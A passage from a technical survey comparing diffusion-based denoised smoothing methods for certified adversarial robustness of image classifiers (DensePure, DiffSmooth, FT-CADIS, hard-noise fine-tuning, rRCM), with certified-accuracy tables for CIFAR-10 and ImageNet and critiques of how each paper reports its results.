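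Xiao and colleagues go further and claim that DensePure with a Wide-ResNet beats DDS with a transformer, except in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet figures at radius 0.25 contradict this, with 72% for the Wide-ResNet and 76% for BEiT. All results in this test are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test images per dataset, too few to settle a four-point difference.

Voting over 40 draws takes so much computation that later comparisons have used versions that need less. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* re-implements DensePure with five reverse steps and several different numbers of votes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses one or five votes, with timesteps spaced 50 apart on a schedule of 1,000. Results labelled "DensePure" can therefore involve very different amounts of computation.

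The second of these papers gives an independent check at stronger noise. It tested 250 ImageNet images, again with BEiT and 10,000 noisy copies of each:

| System | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, one draw | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| DensePure, five draws | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0, in percent, from *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. Abstentions count as failures.*

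With one draw, DensePure does no better than DDS overall. With five draws, it makes up its loss at σ = 1.0 and beats DDS by 4 to 7 points at the two higher noise levels. This supports Xiao and colleagues' main claim that the vote is essential, though the comparison does not include the full 40 draws.

In the same experiment, going from one draw to five lowered DensePure's accuracy from 58.0% to 55.2% at σ = 1.5, and from 46.4% to 45.2% at σ = 2.0, if an abstention counts as correct when the right label is in front. The explanation in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* is that voting pushes the prediction for each noisy copy towards whichever label is already ahead. This is usually the right label on easy images, but it may not be on hard ones.

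Suppose there are only two labels, and the correct one gets 90% of draws on two-fifths of the noisy copies and 40% of draws on the rest. With a single draw per copy, the correct label gets 60% of all votes, so the smoothed classifier is right. With an inner vote of 40 draws per copy, the correct label gets almost every copy in the first group but only about 10% of those in the second. Its total falls to about 46%, so the smoothed classifier is wrong.

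Voting did not reduce certified accuracy in practice. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* reports that the system abstained anyway on every image that voting turned from right to wrong, and that it went from abstaining to certifying on many more images.

### DiffSmooth's local smoothing

DensePure spends nearly all its computation on the diffusion model, which is much slower than a typical classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the diffusion model once per noisy copy, as in DDS, and spend the extra effort on classification. If y is a noisy copy and D(y) the one-step denoised image, DiffSmooth's base classifier is

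f(y) = the label c that maximises (1/m) Σᵢ F_c( D(y) + zᵢ′ ), where zᵢ′ ~ N(0, σ′²I)

Here F_c is the probability that the classifier assigns to label c, m is the number of fresh noise samples, and σ′ is the local noise level, which is at most the main noise level σ. The main experiments use m = 21. The paper sometimes describes this step as a majority vote, but its algorithm averages the classifier's probabilities and picks the label with the highest average.

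Denoising two noisy copies of a photograph usually gives slightly different images, which a classifier may label differently even if a person can hardly tell them apart. Local smoothing averages the classifier's predictions over slightly noisy variants of each denoised image. The distributions of variants for two similar images overlap heavily, so their average predictions are close. This is randomized smoothing on a smaller scale, applied to the denoiser's output.

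The classifier must recognise images with noise of level σ′, so Zhang and colleagues use classifiers trained on noisy images. Some were trained with Cohen and colleagues' method and others with SmoothAdv, which also uses adversarial perturbations during training. None were trained on denoised images. Denoised images are somewhat blurry, and setting the local noise level slightly above the one used in training compensated for this. For the SmoothAdv ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, raising σ′ from 0.25 to 0.27 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 36.6% to 39.6%.

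The published DiffSmooth algorithm treats the denoiser, the local noise and the averaging as one random base classifier and certifies it by the standard procedure, so the certificate needs no assumption about images or the diffusion model. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* objects that DiffSmooth relies on much stronger assumptions than ordinary smoothing, and considers this risky against an adversary, but the objection does not apply to the algorithm as published.

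In a separate theorem, Zhang and colleagues make strong assumptions to bound the distance between the denoised image and the original. They assume that the density of clean images is smooth and that the gradient of the noisy images' log density is bounded at every noise level. The bound equals the distance between the noisy image and the original plus two positive terms, so it cannot show that denoising brings the image closer to the original. No certificate depends on this theorem.

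### DiffSmooth's results

Zhang and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images using 10,000 noisy copies of each. They used published noise-trained ResNet-50s and a BEiT large model that they fine-tuned on noisy images for 30 passes through the training set.

| System | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | | |
| Trained on noisy images, no denoiser | 66.4 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
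| SmoothAdv, no denoiser | 66.6 | 52.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 18.8 |
| DDS, ordinary classifier | 67.4 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| DDS, noise-trained classifier | 48.0 | 40.6 | 29.6 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| DiffSmooth, trained on noisy images | 66.2 | 57.8 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| DiffSmooth, SmoothAdv | 66.2 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| **BEiT large** | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned on noisy images, no denoiser | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
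| DDS, ordinary classifier | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DDS, noise-trained classifier | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
| DiffSmooth, fine-tuned on noisy images | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent by L2 radius, from Zhang and colleagues. Each figure is the best over the noise levels they tried.*

The improvement appears only when the denoiser first removes the heavy noise and local smoothing then adds a little back. Without local noise, a noise-trained classifier gives worse results at small radii on denoised images than it does with no denoiser, presumably because the denoised images lack the noise it was trained on. Local noise without a denoiser also lowers certified accuracy. For a ResNet-50 trained and smoothed at σ = 0.5, adding local noise of 0.25 to the already noisy images cut certified accuracy at radius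 0.5 from 45.2% to 23.8%, and local noise of 0.5 cut it to 1.6%.

Zhang and colleagues highlight two ImageNet results, 53.0% at radius 1.5 for the fine-tuned BEiT and 48.2% at radius 1.0 for the SmoothAdv ResNet-50. The figure at the smaller radius is lower because it comes from a different classifier; the fine-tuned BEiT reaches 63.2% at radius 1.0. The paper's abstract compares the 53.0% with an earlier best of 36.0%, which is the score of the noise-tuned BEiT without a denoiser at σ = 0.5. The noise-tuned BEiT's best score across all noise levels is 38.4%, so the gain is closer to 15 points than 17.

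The ordinary BEiT row for DDS uses the figures Carlini and colleagues published, not results from a rerun on these 500 images. DiffSmooth leads those figures by 6.1 points at radius 0.5 and 14.9 at 1.5. The leads shrink to 3.2 and 6.0 points against the rerun by Xiao and colleagues, which may better reflect what DDS can do. Each DiffSmooth figure is also the best over both σ and σ′, and this wider choice of settings may slightly inflate its results.

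The table bears on the earlier question of how much of DDS's success is due to BEiT. A BEiT fine-tuned on noisy images, with no diffusion model, certifies 70.2% of images at radius 0.5 and 38.4% at 1.5, almost the same as DDS with an ordinary BEiT. It is 2.5 percentage points ahead of DDS at radius 2.0 and 3.9 points ahead at 3.0. The advantage of DDS is that it avoids the fine-tuning. For a defender who can fine-tune the classifier, DDS by itself appears to offer little or no gain in certified accuracy on ImageNet.

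For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-110 throughout, with 100,000 noisy copies of each of 500 images.

| System | Extra data | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images, no denoiser | no | 75.0 | 60.0 | 42.8 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| SmoothAdv, no denoiser | no | 73.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| SmoothAdv, no denoiser | yes | 80.8 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 39.4 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
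| DDS, ordinary classifier | no | 79.0 | 62.0 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
| DiffSmooth, trained on noisy images | no | 78.2 | 67.2 | 59.2 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 16.4 |
| DiffSmooth, SmoothAdv | no | 82.8 | 72.0 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| DiffSmooth, SmoothAdv | yes | 85.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 |

*Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent by L2 radius, from Zhang and colleagues.*

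At radius 0.5, DiffSmooth adds 16.4 points of certified accuracy to a classifier trained only on noisy images, 5.6 to a SmoothAdv classifier, and 2.4 to a SmoothAdv classifier trained with extra data. A classifier that already gives consistent predictions under noise gains less. DiffSmooth still improves each classifier at every radius shown and raises standard accuracy by 3 to 9 points.

### Keeping the number of classifier calls equal

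With m = 21, DiffSmooth calls the classifier 21 times as often as DDS. For a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues limited both methods to the same number of classifier calls, so DiffSmooth used fewer noisy copies. On ImageNet, it used 2,000 copies with five local samples each, for the same total of 10,000 calls as DDS.

| System | Noisy copies × local samples | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
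| **ResNet-50** | | | | | |
| DDS, ordinary classifier | 10,000 × 1 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 |
| DiffSmooth, SmoothAdv | 2,000 × 5 | 57.6 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 28.6 |
| DiffSmooth, SmoothAdv | 10,000 × 21 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 |
| **BEiT large** | | | | | |
| DDS, ordinary classifier | 10,000 × 1 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| DiffSmooth, fine-tuned on noisy images | 2,000 × 5 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 |
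| DiffSmooth, fine-tuned on noisy images | 10,000 × 21 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent by L2 radius, from Zhang and colleagues. For the ResNet-50, the paper prints 20,000 copies instead of 2,000, which would exceed the limit of 10,000 calls.*

DiffSmooth keeps its lead at every radius shown. The comparison favors DDS, because DiffSmooth denoises only 2,000 copies instead of 10,000, and denoising takes most of the running time. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 classifier calls for each system, DiffSmooth with a SmoothAdv classifier certifies 62.8% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 45.8% for DDS with an ordinary classifier.

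BEiT's accuracy at radius 1.5 drops from 53.0% to 40.1% because the number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. With 2,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed about 2.7σ, or 1.35 at σ = 0.5. The system therefore has to use σ = 1.0 to certify a radius of 1.5, and its accuracy is lower at that noise level. Using fewer copies reduces accuracy only slightly at most radii, but sharply just below the ceiling that applied with more copies. Local samples cannot make up for the missing copies, because only the outer votes count towards the confidence bound.

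### The price of a noise-trained classifier

DiffSmooth lacks the main convenience of denoised smoothing, the ability to certify a classifier exactly as its developer released it. The defender needs the classifier's weights, suitable training images and enough computing power to fine-tune a large network. A customer who can reach a model only through a web interface can't use the method unless the model already tolerates noise. Someone also has to train each better classifier to tolerate noise before using it with DiffSmooth.

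The best local noise level also varies with the radius. With BEiT at σ = 1.0, local noise of 0.12 gives a standard accuracy of 62.2% and certifies 18.6% of images at radius 3.0. Local noise of 1.0 lowers standard accuracy to 50.8% but certifies 24.8% of images at the same radius. Each local noise level has its own classifier in these experiments, so the best published results come from several networks.

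A defender could use only the BEiT fine-tuned at σ′ = 0.25. It works at all three main noise levels because the denoiser removes most of the main noise before the image reaches the classifier. It certifies 76.6% of images at radius 0.5, 63.2% at 1.0 and 52.8% at 1.5, all within a percentage point of the best results. At radii 2.0 and 3.0, it falls short of the best results by 3.6 and 4.8 points.

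DensePure needs no training, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet with an ordinary BEiT is slightly higher than DiffSmooth's with a fine-tuned one: 77.8% against 77.2% at radius 0.5, 67.0% against 63.2% at 1.0, and 42.2% against 37.6% at 2.0. But DensePure calls the diffusion model 400 times for every noisy copy, whereas DiffSmooth calls it once. Fine-tuning is done only once, while DensePure's extra calls are repeated for every image, so DiffSmooth uses less compute overall once there are enough images to certify.

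## Fine-tuning the denoiser or the classifier

DensePure and DiffSmooth use extra computation at test time to compensate for imperfect denoised images. A defender can instead train the classifier to handle denoised images, or train the denoiser to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, and the certificate stays valid in both cases.

### What the denoiser gets wrong

Let z be the noise in an image, in standard deviations, and ẑ the diffusion model's estimate of it. On the scale from 0 to 1, one-step denoising then returns

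D(x + σz) = x + σ (z − ẑ)

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* derives an equivalent formula and calls the leftover error a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs no longer follow its training distribution. The same error in ẑ changes a colour value four times as much at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, both the L2 distance and the LPIPS distance (a measure of visual difference) between clean and denoised versions grew with the noise level.

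Part of this error is blur, which a classifier can learn to tolerate, and the rest is changed content. In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) suspect that diffusion models sometimes infer the object from its background. They found that CIFAR-10 ships stay recognisable under much more noise than most other classes, possibly because of the sea around them.

Jeong and Shin call a smoothed classifier's error over-smoothing if no label wins more than half of the votes, and over-confidence if a wrong label does. For DDS on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, over-smoothing affected 43.8% of test images and over-confidence 7.6%. Over-confidence is worse because the system can certify the wrong label instead of abstaining. Votes may split because the noise has destroyed the information, as the term over-smoothing suggests, or because the classifier copes badly with blur.

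### Training the classifier on denoised images

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the training images, denoise them in one step, and continue training the classifier on the results with their true labels, as Carlini and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. They used the same true-label loss that Salman and colleagues tried, but updated the classifier instead of the denoiser.

| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
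|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, unchanged | 83.8 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, unchanged | 88.1 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

*Certified accuracy of DDS on CIFAR-10 in percent by L2 radius, from Carlini and colleagues. Each figure is the best over three noise levels.*

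Fine-tuning adds 8.1 points to the Wide-ResNet at radius 0.5 and 10.3 at radius 1.0, but only 2.5 and 3.4 to the ViT. After fine-tuning, the Wide-ResNet is slightly ahead of the ViT at the two larger radii, even though it has less than half the parameters and uses no extra data. This supports the earlier conclusion that much of the ViT's advantage came from its tolerance of denoised images.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* explains why the method works with Jensen's inequality. Let F_y be the probability that the classifier gives the true label on one denoised copy. Because −log is a convex function,

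−log( E[F_y] ) ≤ E[ −log F_y ]

where both averages are over the smoothing noise. The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, which is close to what the smoothed classifier uses, and the right side is the loss that fine-tuning minimizes. Reducing the right side therefore lowers a ceiling on the left.

However, the loss of the averaged prediction can be much lower than the average of the losses when the classifier gets some copies wrong. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another, the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.69, while the average of the two losses is 1.20, with 96% of it coming from the second copy. Training on the average loss therefore responds mostly to copies that the classifier gets wrong. Some of these are blurry images it could learn to label, but others now show a different object, and learning to give them the original label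 may do harm.

Carlini and colleagues say that fine-tuning takes negligible compute compared with training the two models, but acknowledge that the result is no longer strictly off-the-shelf. The defender needs the classifier's weights and labelled training images. The best results require a separate fine-tuned classifier for each noise level.

### Training the diffusion model through the classifier

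Jeong and Shin leave the classifier frozen and fine-tune the diffusion model, as Salman and colleagues did with their smaller denoisers. They add two losses to the diffusion model's usual one. The first is a Brier loss, the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities and the correct answer:

L_Brier = E[ 1(ŷ = y or p ≤ 0.5) · ‖F(D(x + δ)) − e_y‖² ]

Here δ is the smoothing noise, ŷ is the label the classifier gives to the denoised image, p is the probability it assigns to that label, and e_y is a vector with 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. The factor 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore skips images whose predicted label is wrong and has a probability above 0.5. In those cases, the denoiser has probably produced a convincing picture of something else.

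When a prediction is already good, improving it further lowers squared error (the Brier loss) much less than log loss. With two labels, raising the true label's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the log loss by 0.59 and the Brier loss by 0.48. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the log loss by another 0.095 but the Brier loss by only 0.02. Certification counts only the top label for each noisy copy of the input, so near-certainty on a single copy doesn't help.

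The second loss targets over-confidence. Counting the votes for every training image would take too long, so Jeong and Shin draw just two noisy copies and check whether the classifier gives both the same wrong label:

L_AC = 1(ŷ₁ = ŷ₂ and ŷ₁ ≠ y) · ( ‖p₁ − sg(p₁)‖² + ‖p₂‖² )

The vectors p₁ and p₂ hold the classifier's probabilities for the two copies, and sg(p₁) is p₁ treated as a constant during training. Jeong and Shin include the first term to keep p₁ from changing, but its value and gradient are always zero, so as written it has no effect. The second term is smallest when p₂ gives every label the same probability, so minimizing it makes the smoothed classifier more likely to abstain than to certify a wrong label. Jeong and Shin call this the anti-consistency loss.

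The full objective is the diffusion model's usual loss plus λ(L_Brier + αL_AC), with α = 1 and λ set to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on ImageNet. The small λ keeps the model close to its original behaviour. At λ = 0.1, accuracy fell without much gain in robustness.

| Fine-tuned part | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.3 | 62.0 | 50.6 | 39.3 | 31.0 | 22.9 |
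| Diffusion model | 75.1 | 64.1 | 53.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 | 25.0 |
| Classifier | 76.0 | 64.7 | 52.7 | 42.1 | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| Both | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.5 | 43.8 | 32.5 | 25.8 |

*Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, in percent by L2 radius, from Jeong and Shin. The classifier is a ViT.*

Fine-tuning the diffusion model improves certified accuracy about as much as fine-tuning the classifier. Fine-tuning both adds little more, apparently because each corrects mostly the same errors. At σ = 1.0, however, fine-tuning the diffusion model helps more, raising certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 32.5% to 36.7%.

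Jeong and Shin tested the losses separately only in a system that combines three noise levels. The Brier loss raised that system's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 37.4% to 41.7%, compared with 39.6% for ordinary cross-entropy. It also lowered standard accuracy from 80.5% to 77.6%. Adding the anti-consistency loss raised standard accuracy to 79.6% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 1.2 points. On ImageNet, they report fine-tuning only as an addition to such combined systems, where it raised certified accuracy by about 2 points at radius 0.5 and lowered it by half a point at radius 2.0.

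This approach preserves more of the original promise than classifier fine-tuning does, since the classifier stays as released and one diffusion model serves every noise level. But the ImageNet model, which has 552 million parameters, took about four days to train on eight graphics cards. Both of Jeong and Shin's losses also need gradients through the classifier, although they say the method suits classifiers available only through a web interface. A customer of such a service would have to train with a surrogate or estimate the gradients from queries, with the drawbacks already described.

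### Choosing which denoised images to learn from

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, return to training the classifier but leave out images whose content the denoiser seems to have changed. Their method, FT-CADIS, makes M denoised copies of each training image and keeps those that the classifier currently labels correctly. It then minimizes the usual cross-entropy on the copies it kept:

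L_SCE = (1/M) Σ ℓ_CE( F(x̂), y ), summed over the kept copies x̂

If the classifier gets every copy wrong, the method keeps the one with the highest score for the true label, since otherwise training would start very slowly.

The selection rule can exclude blurry copies that the classifier has not yet learned to recognise, as well as copies in which the object has changed. Jang and colleagues therefore repeat the selection at every training step, so that copies can re-enter as the classifier improves. Compared with selecting the copies once at the start, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 27.3% to 32.4% in a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1.0, but lowered standard accuracy from 53.4% to 48.1%.

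FT-CADIS also has an adversarial loss, which applies only to images whose M copies all pass the selection. For each copy, the method searches within a small L2 distance for a change that moves the classifier's prediction as far as possible from its average over the copies. The loss is the largest such difference:

L_MAdv = 1(all M copies kept) · maxᵢ max KL( F(x̂ᵢ + δᵢ), F̄ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

F̄ is the average prediction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The total loss is L_SCE + λL_MAdv.

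| Training loss | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all copies | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| Cross-entropy on all copies, with adversarial loss | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| Full FT-CADIS | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| FT-CADIS, adversarial loss on every image | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

*Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, in percent by L2 radius, from Jang and colleagues, on 1,000 images.*

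Leaving hallucinated images out of the cross-entropy loss lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points, although Jang and colleagues argue that learning from these images harms accuracy. It raises accuracy at radius 1.0 by only 1.3 points, less than half as much as the adversarial loss does. Choosing which images to include matters far more for the adversarial loss. When that loss applied to every image, the classifier did hardly better than one that always gives the same answer.

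For ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used a ViT with 87 million parameters, less than a third of BEiT large. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes a layer's weight matrix and learns a small correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. Training changed only 0.9 million parameters, most of them in the final classification layer, where LoRA was not applied. Full fine-tuning gave almost the same average certified radius, 1.013 compared with 1.001 for LoRA.

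| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, BEiT large | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | not listed |
| FT-CADIS, ViT | 71.9 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 30.7 |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent by L2 radius, from Jang and colleagues. Both systems use the same diffusion model, 10,000 noisy copies per image and 1,000 images.*

The gain is less than one percentage point at radius 0.5 but almost 10 at radius 2.0, where DDS was most limited by inconsistent votes. This comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the ViT, although smaller than BEiT, was pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. A CIFAR-10 test isolates that effect by using the same ResNet-110 in both systems. At σ = 0.5, FT-CADIS raised certified accuracy from 50.2% to 53.9% at radius 0.5 and from 30.9% to 38.3% at radius 1.0, but standard accuracy fell from 75.0%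 to 68.8%.

FT-CADIS therefore still requires a little retraining. The owner can keep one copy of the original network and store a small set of changes for each noise level. Jang and colleagues report that it takes 8.4 GPU-days on ImageNet, compared with 32 for fine-tuning the diffusion model. But their method needs a separate run for each noise level, so covering all three would take about 25 GPU-days. They also acknowledge that it cannot be applied directly to a model whose weights are secret.

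### Training against the hardest noise

FT-CADIS discards denoised images that the classifier gets wrong, whereas *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* deliberately looks for them. Its objective for the classifier's weights φ is

min over φ of E[ max over z of −log F_y( D(x + σz) ) ]

Nobody can find the worst noise exactly, so training starts from a random draw and moves it in the direction that increases the classifier's loss:

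z ← z + η · sign( ∇_z loss )

The gradient passes through both the classifier and the diffusion model, but training updates only the classifier. The main experiments use a single step, with η = 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

Even one such step is large compared with the changes that a certificate covers. On a 224 by 224 image at σ = 0.5, it has an L2 size of about 0.05 × 0.5 × 388, or 9.7, where 388 is the square root of the number of colour values. Certificates at that noise level cover changes of at most about 1.6. The method is therefore searching for noise that makes the denoiser's errors as confusing as possible, not for attacks of the certified size. Larger steps distort the images badly, so the step size has to be small enough to preserve the content.

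| DDS with | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged classifier | 45.2 | 23.0 | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Fine-tuning on random noise | 57.0 | 42.8 | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Fine-tuning on hard noise | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

*Certified accuracy in percent by dataset and L2 radius, from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The classifiers are a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and BEiT-v2 base for ImageNet.*

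Searching for hard noise beats random noise in every column, by 6 points at radius 0.5 on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 images but the ImageNet figures come from 100, so 6 points on ImageNet is six images. The paper's average certified radii are not comparable with those in other papers, probably because they leave out the images that the system got wrong. The reported average at σ = 0.5 on ImageNet is 1.367, but a system that is right on 79% of images and can certify no radius above 1.60 cannot average more than about 1.26 over the whole test set.

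It is unclear whether discarding difficult images or seeking them out works better. Both papers tested a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, and hard noise reached 62.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 53.9% for FT-CADIS. But fine-tuning on random noise reached 55.8% in the hard-noise paper, so some of the gap must come from other differences in training or testing. The two approaches may be less opposed than they seem, since FT-CADIS also uses an adversarial loss, and the single small step used to make noise harder may leave most images recognisable.

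Like FT-CADIS, this method requires the classifier's weights and labelled images. It updates the classifier rather than a small add-on, and each training step must also compute gradients through the off-the-shelf diffusion model, which stays unchanged.

### One model instead of two

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* avoids the mismatch by classifying noisy images directly, without denoising them first. Its model, rRCM, is a vision transformer that uses the range of noise levels from diffusion models but needs no diffusion model in training or in use.

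Pretraining takes an image x, one draw of noise z, and two neighbouring noise levels t and t′, and forms x + tz and x + t′z. The network turns each into a vector of length one, and training pulls the two vectors together while pushing apart those from different images. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the two vectors for image i, the loss for that image is

−log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ) ], with τ = 0.2

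where the sum runs over all the images in the batch. Matching each level to its neighbour gradually links heavily noised images to clean ones. Matching them to the clean image directly worked less well as the gap in noise grew. A second loss of the same form compares differently cropped and recoloured versions of clean images, because without it the network tends to learn trivial representations.

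The next stage trains the network to predict labels at one chosen noise level. The loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty for different predictions on two noisy copies of an image, plus a smaller term that favours confident predictions. A vision transformer learned poorly when trained this way from scratch but converged smoothly after pretraining.

| Model | Noisy copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
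|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 10,000 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 100,000 | 63.0 | 45.6 | 34.8 | 28.0 | 22.6 |
| rRCM, 177 million parameters | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| DDS, rerun | 10,000 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 17.2 |

*Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images in percent by L2 radius, from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*.*

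The larger rRCM beats this rerun of DDS by 3 points at radius 0.5 and about 11 at radius 2.0. However, the rerun used a transformer with 81.35% standard accuracy, and its results are well below the published ones with BEiT. Compared with the published results, rRCM is 7 points behind at radius 0.5 and 3 ahead at radius 2.0. Its results are more impressive because it was pretrained only on ImageNet, and they were still improving with model size.

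rRCM does not reuse existing models. Pretraining ran for 600,000 steps of 4,096 images, or about 1,900 passes through ImageNet, and training with labels added 150 passes for each noise level. A defender could reduce the label training by using one model at more than one noise level. The larger model trained for σ = 1.0 also works at σ = 0.25, where it certifies 60.4% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 64.0% for the model trained for that noise level. Once trained, rRCM needs far less computation per image than any system with a diffusion model.

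### The best published results on ImageNet

Jang and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet at every radius they tested, but their comparison leaves out DensePure and DiffSmooth. With those included, the figures published up to September 2025 are as follows:

| System | Classifier | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | BEiT large, unchanged | 500 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
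| DiffSmooth | BEiT large, fine-tuned | 500 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |
| Hard-noise training | BEiT-v2 base, fine-tuned | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| FT-CADIS | ViT, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 39.4 | not listed |
| rRCM | trained from scratch | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | not listed |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent by L2 radius. Each figure is the best over the noise levels tested.*

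DensePure leads at small radii, though its lead over DiffSmooth at radius 0.5 is too small to be meaningful. Hard-noise training has the highest figure at radius 3.0, but a score of 29% on 100 images is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 21% to 39%, which easily includes the DensePure and DiffSmooth figures. DensePure has the best-supported results overall and is the only system in the table that uses both models exactly as released.

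The number of noisy copies hardly affects this ranking. Only the rRCM figures come from 100,000 copies, and increasing the number from 10,000 added at most one point for the smaller rRCM. Pretraining data probably matters more. BEiT large was pretrained on ImageNet-22k and the FT-CADIS classifier on LAION-2B, while rRCM used only the standard ImageNet training set. rRCM has some of the best results among systems limited to that set. However, DensePure with a Wide-ResNet reached 61% at radius 0.75 in a small test, which is probably higher than rRCM would score there.

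Fine-tuning brings a one-step system close to DensePure under heavy noise. At σ = 1.0, FT-CADIS certifies 60.7% of images at radius 0.5 and 39.4% at radius 2.0, compared with 61.4% and 42.2% for DensePure. FT-CADIS calls the diffusion model once per noisy copy, while DensePure calls it 400 times. The fine-tuned classifiers were all tested with one-step denoising, so it is unknown whether they would also improve DensePure.

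## Using several noise levels for one input

Results tables usually report the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius, and Jeong and Shin object that no single classifier achieves the whole row. In the DDS row for ImageNet, the 82.8% at radius 0 comes from smoothing at σ = 0.25, but the 13.1% at radius 3.0 comes from σ = 1.0. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 gives no certificates at radius 1.0 or beyond, and raising σ to 1.0 lowers standard accuracy to 60.0%.

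Such a row assumes that the defender knows which radius matters. This is a slightly weaker assumption than the one Jeong and Shin describe, that the right noise level is already known for each test image. Someone who cares only about radius 1.0 can smooth every image at σ = 0.5 and truthfully report 54.3%. The row is misleading when readers take it for the performance of one system, or compare it with a system that has to handle all radii at once.

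### Why the choice of noise needs its own guarantee

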